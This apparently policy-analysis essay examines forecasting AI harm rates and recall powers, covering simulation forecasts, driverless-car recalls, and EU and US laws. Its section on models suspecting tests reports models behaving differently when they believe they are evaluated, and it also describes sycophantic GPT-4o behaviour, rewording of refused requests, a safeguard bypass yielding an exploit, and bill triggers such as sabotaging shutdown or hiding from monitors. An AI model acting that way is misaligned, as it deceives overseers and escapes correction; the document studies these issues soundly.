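Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the actual rate and 19 were within a factor of four. The remaining forecast was for the calculator behaviour, which was 21 times as common as predicted. These errors are far smaller than those in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, mainly because Williams and colleagues counted behaviours common enough to observe directly and used the kind of conversation the new model would face.

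A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did about as well as the simulation. It put 13 of the 20 rates within a factor of two, and its largest error was about fivefold. The simulation was more accurate in 11 categories, but its average score was no better. It did have an advantage when behaviour changed, correctly predicting the direction of 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold across several releases. A regulator who wants to know whether a patch will reduce a harm could use such a forecast even if the predicted total is unreliable.

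Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as imperfect reproductions of the tools the model could use. Without those differences, they calculate, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Ordinary engineering can reduce some of these differences, but tools are harder to reproduce when an agent edits files or contacts other computers.

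They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. Whatever the cause, a forecast that treats the rate as fixed will understate the uncertainty, as such forecasts did for Backblaze's hard drives.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts of this kind. Replacing OpenAI's private records with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.4-fold. Such forecasts would still be accurate enough for a regulator to question a developer's figures, at least for ordinary chat.

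Neither version can measure the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Serious harm occurs at that once-in-10-million rate in the chat service with 60 predicted harms a quarter. They propose sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues did with model answers.

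### From harmful outputs to harmed people

All these experiments count outputs, while a recall rule would usually count injuries, deaths or losses. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional or similar beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, 600 million sessions with one reply each would contain about 31,000 such replies. About three of them would lead to serious harm if the share were one in 10,000, and about 3,100 would if it were one in ten. The experiments do not measure this share, which matters as much here as the FAA's guess about pilots did for the 737 MAX.

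Grading mistakes are another source of error. If 5 in 100,000 replies are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 10 in 100,000 harmless ones, two-thirds of the flagged replies are false alarms. Checking the forecast against real use may not reveal this, because Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release. If a grader tripled the count both times, the forecast would still look accurate.

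Real users also send different queries from testers. Every query in the misuse experiment by Jones and colleagues was an attempt to obtain harmful information. To use their result to predict how many harmful outputs a public service will produce, a forecaster would need to know how many such attempts people will make, which can't be learned by testing the model. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from real conversations, but a model with new abilities may attract users who weren't part of those conversations. Williams and colleagues also excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and traffic from outside developers' software.

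The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but some users adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who gets a refusal will reword the request, and the experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how effective rewording can be. The attacker may then share whatever wording works. In the example above, the worst of 100,000 queries succeeds once in 60 tries, so if 10,000 people each tried it once, they would obtain about 170 harmful answers. Worst-query risk is then more informative than aggregate risk, because one query has become a large part of the traffic.

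### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the institute's findings, states that in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

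Other models can also tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company.

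Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 episodes when it believes the situation is real and once in 10,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test episodes and 5% of real ones, it will misbehave about seven times as often in real episodes as in test episodes. More testing of the same kind would not correct this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong rate.

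A test could also overstate the harm a model would do in ordinary use, if the model behaves worse because it thinks nobody can be hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a security incident in which a model targeted real people during a test, and found that the model often reasoned that such people were simulated.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. Some experiments reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that awareness changes behaviour in different directions in different models, while others found little effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no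 estimate of how those choices would have differed without that awareness. A forecaster therefore cannot simply multiply a test result by a correction factor.

Using real conversations removes much of the problem of models recognizing tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Real conversations help less with dangerous tasks that few people have yet given to a model. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model might reasonably suspect a test whenever it meets such a task. The test can still be a fair guide if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use.

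### What a tenfold error means for a fixed limit

Suppose a regulator's limit is 50 serious harms a year. The table shows how low or high a forecast must be for the regulator to know whether the count will exceed that limit, if the forecast can be wrong by a given factor in either direction.

| Largest likely error | Count stays below 50 if the forecast is below | Count passes 50 if the forecast is above |
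|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 25 | 100 |
| 4-fold | 12.5 | 200 |
| 10-fold | 5 | 500 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 | 1,000 |

If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, any forecast between 5 and 500 leaves it uncertain whether the true number exceeds the limit. A forecast of 60 would be little better than a coin toss for deciding this. An error that large makes no difference only when the forecast is very far from the limit, as the lifetime forecast for the 737 MAX was.

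Errors this large also mean that the expected number of harms can exceed the recall limit even when the true number will probably fall below it. Suppose that the limit is 50 harms, the best guess is 10, the true count is equally likely to be higher or lower than that guess, and there is a 72% chance that it lies within a factor of ten. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of passing 50 is only about 23%. But the expected count is about 97, because the true count can exceed the guess by much more than it can fall short. A regulator who recalls a system only when it is more likely than not to pass the limit would leave this one in use, while one who considers a recall worth its cost once expected harms exceed 50 would recall it.

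About half of that expected count comes from a 1.5% chance of more than 1,000 harms. No experiment has shown that forecasters can estimate such a small chance, so the figure of 97 depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. If 75% of errors were within a factor of two, as in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, the expected count would be about 12, and both regulators would leave the system in use.

The error can shrink after release. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live queries, so that a developer can watch the highest elicitation probabilities rise and estimate how much longer the service can run at low risk. The forecast would then use real users' queries, and the forecaster could refit the line as users changed their behaviour. To count the harms that result from harmful outputs, the developer would still need records of what happened to those users.

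## What recalls and incident records of deployed AI systems show

Harm from AI is easiest to count in driverless cars, because collisions usually leave a record and operators know how far their cars have driven. Driverless cars also fall under US vehicle-defect law, so their operators file recall reports with NHTSA. One of those reports contains an estimate of how often an accident would recur.

### Cruise's estimate

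On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but still hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging the person forward. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

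Cruise spent three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating similar situations. On 26 October it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. It paused its driverless fleet and a week later recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise reported that the car would have stayed still with the updated software.

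Cruise's figure is a rate, so predicting the number of collisions also requires a mileage. In October 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, a fleet with Cruise's fault would average one to ten such collisions a year, and the actual number could vary by chance from 0 to about 17. Cruise did not state how likely the true rate was to lie within its range, so a regulator could not treat the range as a prediction interval.

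The estimate also seems somewhat optimistic given Cruise's own record. If its cars had driven five million miles without a driver by then, the estimated rates imply only a 5% to 39% chance that such a collision would already have happened. But Cruise made the estimate only because of the accident, so this comparison is biased in the same way as the one for the 737 MAX.

Cruise gave the estimate as one of several reasons for the pause. Another was that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended the company's driverless permits two days earlier. Cruise might not have stopped the fleet because of the estimate alone. In a separate recall earlier that year, Cruise had made a bolder forecast, in effect predicting zero recurrences, when it concluded that a fault "would not recur" after a software update.

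### Six Waymo recalls

The table lists six recalls that Waymo filed from May 2025 to November 2026.

| Filed | Fault | Events reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions, no injuries | Software update, completed in December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 12 traffic citations, no collisions | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
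| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 1 car on a flooded road | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final fix |
| July 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 13 entries | Freeway limits, then a software update in June |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 entries, no collisions or injuries | No freeway driving, until a final fix |
| November 2026 | Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | 1 collision | Software update, completed on 6 November |

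None of the first four filings includes a predicted number of future events or a rate, and the legal test of "unreasonable risk" does not require either. A single event led to the flood recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its cars the same day and decided on a recall four days later.

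In four of the six cases, Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed the recall. It had updated every car by 26 December 2024 to avoid gates and chains, but did not decide on a recall until the following May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives "regulatory reporting obligations" as the reason. By then, a count predicted on the assumption that nobody would intervene was no longer relevant. A forecast of how often the updated cars would still hit gates would have been useful. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood but gave no figure.

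The freeway entries show that harms from shared software can be far from independent. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. When one car misreads a closure, others that reach it may well misread it too. If the 13 entries were independent, the standard deviation of such a count would be √13, or about 3.6. If the three days are the independent events, it is √(1² + 5² + 7²), or about 8.7. In that case, a forecaster who treated the entries as independent would make the prediction interval less than half as wide as it should be.

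### Whether the patches worked

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of one media report. The agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

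Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its cars' driving past stopped school buses to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements, and some cars wrongly concluded that they were blocking the bus and should move. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 18 million miles in those two months, which gives one citation per 1.5 million miles. Dividing by the roughly 130 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven since the service began would make the rate look seven times lower, but most of those miles were driven before the release.

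The number of incidents was uncertain too. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 in that city alone. Five happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about software updates. Citations leave out any incident that no police officer or camera recorded, and the district may have included incidents with other causes.

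Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the remedy was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after the update.

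The cars drove much further after the update, covering at least 100 million miles in the following year, compared with about 18 million before it. Even if the update had cut the incident rate by 80%, slightly more than half of the incidents would have come afterwards, so the number of later incidents does not by itself show that the update failed to reduce the rate. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the behaviour, and where school buses are involved, that may be reason enough to demand a better update.

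NHTSA could have judged the patch much sooner if Waymo had published a forecast with it. Suppose Waymo had predicted at most one incident per 20 million miles. At two million miles a week, that is an average of one incident every ten weeks. If the forecast were right, the chance of four or more incidents in the first ten weeks would have been about 2%.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026 with a software patch meant to recognize construction zones better, but this patch also fell short. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. California's DMV then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent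 hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Safer than human drivers, with defects

Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over the same period than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 841 crashes. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) notes that this was the first time the company had expressed its record as a number of crashes avoided. Like a predicted count, the calculation multiplies exposure by a rate, but it uses the crash rate of human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over 271 million miles, and Waymo's cars had about 185.

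Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes. With so few, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, even if the estimated human crash rate is exactly right.

The human crash rate is itself an estimate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, matched the human figures to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Without that matching, a company could look safer just by driving on easier roads.

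*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from the US insurance industry's road-safety institute (IIHS), found a similar advantage over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police. The reduction in police-reported crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

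The 68% reduction depends on a judgement about which crashes to count. Driverless-car companies have to report even minor bumps, while human drivers often do not. The researchers therefore read each crash description and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, they judged that 22% of the crashes definitely or possibly met that standard. If they had counted twice as many driverless crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure, and that they did not use freeways during the study period.

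The comparison with human drivers matters when a regulator is considering withdrawing the cars, but not when it is considering a patch. If Waymo had withdrawn its cars and people had driven the same 271 million miles, there would have been about 841 more injury crashes. A patch leaves the cars on the road, so the relevant comparison is between the cars with and without the fault. If one fault had caused 10 of the 185 injury crashes, fixing it would have prevented those 10, however badly people drive. Waymo seems to have accepted this reasoning for school buses. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses and still decided on a recall.

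California's freeway ban is a harder case because it moves some trips to human drivers, and the IIHS results don't show whether human drivers or self-driving cars are safer on freeways. The construction workers at risk also don't choose the ride, as passengers do, and a high risk to so small a group would barely change an average over all miles.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

Chatbot developers have excellent records of how people use their products but poor records of the harm those products cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and could validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

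On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The company released the update and later called that decision wrong.

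OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the update had harmed or would harm, and it hardly needed one to justify restoring the earlier version. Restoring an earlier version is a patch with unusually few drawbacks. Users kept a working product, unlike those who lost Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and the replacement already had a long record of use. If the reversal cost $200,000 and each serious harm cost $100,000, preventing two such harms would cover the expense. A forecast matters more when the earlier version has a serious flaw, such as a security hole that the update had closed.

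### Signs of crisis among users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's weekly figures estimate how many users appear to be in crisis, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many people are in crisis whether or not they use a chatbot. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Someone who tells ChatGPT about such thoughts may receive good advice, poor advice or a reply that makes no difference. The weekly figures also cannot be added up to get a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. OpenAI warned that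 these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably.

The number of harms the system causes depends on a comparison:

harms caused = number of users × (risk with the system − risk without it)

Suppose 1% of the 1.2 million people, or 12,000, would seriously harm themselves within a month if they had no chatbot. Using ChatGPT would cause 1,200 more cases if it raised the risk to 1.1%, and prevent 1,200 if it lowered the risk to 0.9%. OpenAI's estimate would be 1.2 million either way. Researchers would need to follow about 163,000 people in each of two comparable groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%. Randomly withholding a chatbot from one group would be difficult, and people who choose to confide in one probably differ from those who do not.

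A count of bad replies comes closer to what a regulator needs. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. However, OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would greatly overstate the number of bad replies if ordinary conversations are easier. The comparison between versions is more useful because it suggests that the update reduced bad replies by about 60% in the same kind of conversation.

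### Incident databases and medical devices

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that relies largely on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Nobody knows how much AI use grew that year. If it doubled, incidents per use fell by 22%. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, which would raise the count even if failures were no more frequent.

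Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents a database misses by comparing two independent lists. Suppose hospitals report 40 injuries from a chatbot, its developer reports 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The hospitals' list contains 40% of the developer's cases. If it contains the same share of all cases, there were about 100 injuries, though the two lists together include only 58. This estimate is usually too low, because severe injuries are more likely to appear on both lists.

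Data on driverless cars are better because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. But *Rise of the machines* had to rely on Waymo itself for the driverless mileage. IIHS wants a national system for reporting both crashes and mileage. Its study found current federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

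Recalls of medical devices that use AI are recorded, but there is no public count of the patients exposed to the devices. Lee, Patel and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 such devices that the FDA had authorized by late 2024. Sixty of them, or 6%, had been involved in 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. A scanner used in thousands of hospitals has far more chances to reveal a fault than one used in only a few, so these figures can't be converted into a rate of harm without patient numbers.

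About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that many faults appear early, when there is the least data for a forecast. This share is probably somewhat inflated because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The same censoring problem arises with products that have not yet failed.

The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. After its 2023 recall, Cruise wrote that it would probably file more recalls as its software improved. A company that looks hard for faults and reports each one will have more recalls on record than a company that does neither.

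### How updates age the data

A software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, and the harmful version of GPT-4o was in full use for only a few days. Forecasters who use only data from the current version may have almost none, but if they pool data from all versions, they may miss a new fault.

A compromise is to treat earlier versions as evidence about the range of rates a new version might have. Suppose a chat service's past versions averaged one serious harm per 10 million sessions, with a standard deviation across versions of half that rate. In a standard Bayesian calculation, this history counts for as much as four observed harms in 40 million sessions. At 200 million sessions a month, the new version's own record would carry equal weight after six days and five times as much after a month.

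That calculation assumes the developer learns of each harm immediately. If reports take two months to arrive and a new version comes out every month, the developer replaces each version before learning how much harm it did. Testing for known faults before each release can partly compensate for this delay, but OpenAI had no such test for flattery.

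## What triggers withdrawal in AI laws, bills and government orders

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o voluntarily, without having to prove anything. A government needs a legal power to force a withdrawal, and what officials must show depends on the power. Under the main AI laws, bills and orders in the European Union and the United States, the trigger is a broken rule, an incident that has already happened, or an official's judgement that a risk is too great. None of them uses a predicted number of harms.

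### The duty on companies in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places the first duty to act on the company that provides the AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. High-risk systems are those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, or for safety functions in regulated products.

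A reasonable suspicion is enough, but it must concern a breach of the rules, whatever the amount of harm. A hiring tool with incomplete technical documentation would trigger the duty even if it had never harmed anyone. A provider that learns its system presents a risk must also investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

Companies do not have to follow Article 20 yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed it, along with most other rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may be short for software that changes every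 month, but a company could try to prolong it by keeping each change small.

### What European authorities must find

National authorities can act under Article 79, which the amendments left unchanged. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the authority finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system.

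A forecast of harm could therefore justify an investigation, but a recall under Article 79 also requires a breach. The deadline of fifteen working days is long for a widely used service. The chat service with 60 predicted harms a quarter would cause about 14 in those three weeks.

Article 79 has applied since August 2026, but until the high-risk rules take effect there are few rules for a system to break. One is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It covers systems made for that purpose, and other systems if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. "Reproducible" comes closer than most of the Act's wording to a test of how often a model fails. The European Union sets no numerical threshold, though an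 output that a tester can obtain once in 20 tries is surely reproducible and one that appears once in 10 million tries probably is not.

Authorities can also act against a high-risk system that breaks no rule. If an authority finds that such a system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk (SpringLex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, 2024). A predicted count of harms would be directly relevant to that finding. However, the postponement includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 82 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

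EU product law, on which the AI Act builds, does mention probability. *Product presenting a serious risk*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), gives the legal definition of a serious risk as one whose combination of probability and severity requires rapid intervention. Like the Commission's grid for consumer products, the definition does not include the number of people exposed.

### The AI Office and general-purpose models

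The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is usually the authority for a chatbot built by the company that developed the underlying model. The July 2026 amendments gave it sole responsibility for most such systems, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can open an investigation on "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. Before finding a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company can see the file, subject to limits, and can offer commitments that the AI Office may make binding. The Office must publish its decisions.

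The European Commission has a separate power over the models themselves. According to its *Article 93* page, it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models) if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

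Oddly, the article requires serious and substantiated concern only for safeguards, the milder measure. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", like any other request under the article. A court might well demand at least as much evidence for a recall as for a safeguard, but the article does not require it. The article also leaves the Commission free to use a forecast, including one with a wide prediction interval.

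### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to let the government shut down advanced AI systems. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The sponsor's draft of the bill, dated 13 July, is narrower (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). It does not use the term "catastrophic harm", and the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

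Any of four events outside testing would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

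Only the second item on the list requires harm. A coding agent that pursued an unintended goal by switching off a safety check might qualify even if nobody lost any money. A chatbot that gave fatal advice would not qualify until at least ten people had died, unless it also met another item on the list. The bill is unclear about whether deaths from separate conversations would be added together. If they were, and a quarter of the chat service's 20 harms a month were fatal, the government would gain the power to act after about two months. If they were counted separately, it might never gain that power.

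Under the bill, officials could order a shutdown only after an incident had occurred, no matter how likely a first incident was. They would not need to show that the incident was likely to recur, but the order would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. A lower standard, "evidence of a credible risk", appears only in a passage on the technical controls that companies might have to build. Those controls include slowing a system down, disabling one capability, returning to an earlier version and shutting the system down fully.

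O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed similar measures in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), drawing on incident response in cybersecurity. They recommended that developers prepare these measures in advance and keep control over access to their models, since developers cannot use most of the measures without that control.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, every model would be exempt in its first calendar year, when people know least about it. If it means advanced AI in general, the bill would cover the largest developers' systems from the day of release. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within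 90 days of enactment and then every year.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

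The bill, H.R. 9917, had not advanced past introduction in the US House of Representatives by the start of August. It will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on an export-control power not written for AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required the company to obtain a licence before exporting the two models or making them available to any foreign person, anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) notes that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

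Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. That rule allows Commerce to act on an "unacceptable risk" of such use, a phrase with no numerical meaning. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and identified no military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

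According to the essay, these powers probably do not cover a chatbot. Export rules apply when a company releases technology, and a chatbot user sees only the model's replies, not its weights. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its replies. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on the ground that access to a hosted model is not a release.

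The government's fullest public account came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he refused to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the letter came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carries out such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. S&P's report gives no findings from the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how likely or severe a harm officials had in mind.

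Anthropic's account is far more detailed. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all eight succeeded.

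If Anthropic is right, the shutdown prevented very little harm, because anyone who wanted this help could get it elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only the tasks in one report. A technique that unlocks a harmless task might also unlock a dangerous one, and on 12 June officials may not have known what else this technique could unlock. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the underlying model's unique hacking abilities. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

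The shutdown cut off every customer from Fable 5 for about 18 days. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so users lost only the added value of Fable 5 over those models. If 100 million people would each have paid 10 cents a day for that added value, the shutdown cost them $180 million. If preventing a serious harm is worth $100,000, the shutdown would have had to prevent 1,800 serious harms to be worth that cost. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the reports of Kessler's testimony include an estimate of the cost to users or the number of serious harms prevented.

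The order's ending was no clearer than its beginning. On 26 June, when the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected organizations, Lutnick wrote that negotiations had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Four days later, he publicly confirmed the relaxation of the remaining controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had no published rule establishing that its new classifier would be enough to get the controls lifted. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it performed worse than before.

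### One catastrophe or many small harms

Two American states set numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a type listed in the law, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

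These figures describe the size of a single event, rather than limiting the total number of harms predicted. The chat service with 60 serious harms a quarter would cause 240 a year, nearly five times California's figure, but would pose no catastrophic risk under SB 53 because each harm happens to a different person in a separate conversation. The hypothetical model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people could qualify, despite its low expected toll. That would depend on whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material", which SB 53 leaves open.

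SB 53 also gives no official the power to recall a model. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Those reports could provide some data for a forecast, but only for the kinds of incident the law covers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to step in earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Before training is complete, there is no record of use from which to predict the number of harms, so officials would have to rely on the model's expected capabilities.

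### What a forecast of 60 harms could lead to

The table shows what officials could do if they had a credible forecast that a hosted chat service would cause 60 serious harms next quarter but knew of no harm so far.

| Power | Effect of the forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | None, unless the service is a high-risk system and the forecast gives its provider reason to suspect a breach |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Could start an evaluation, but a recall requires a breach |
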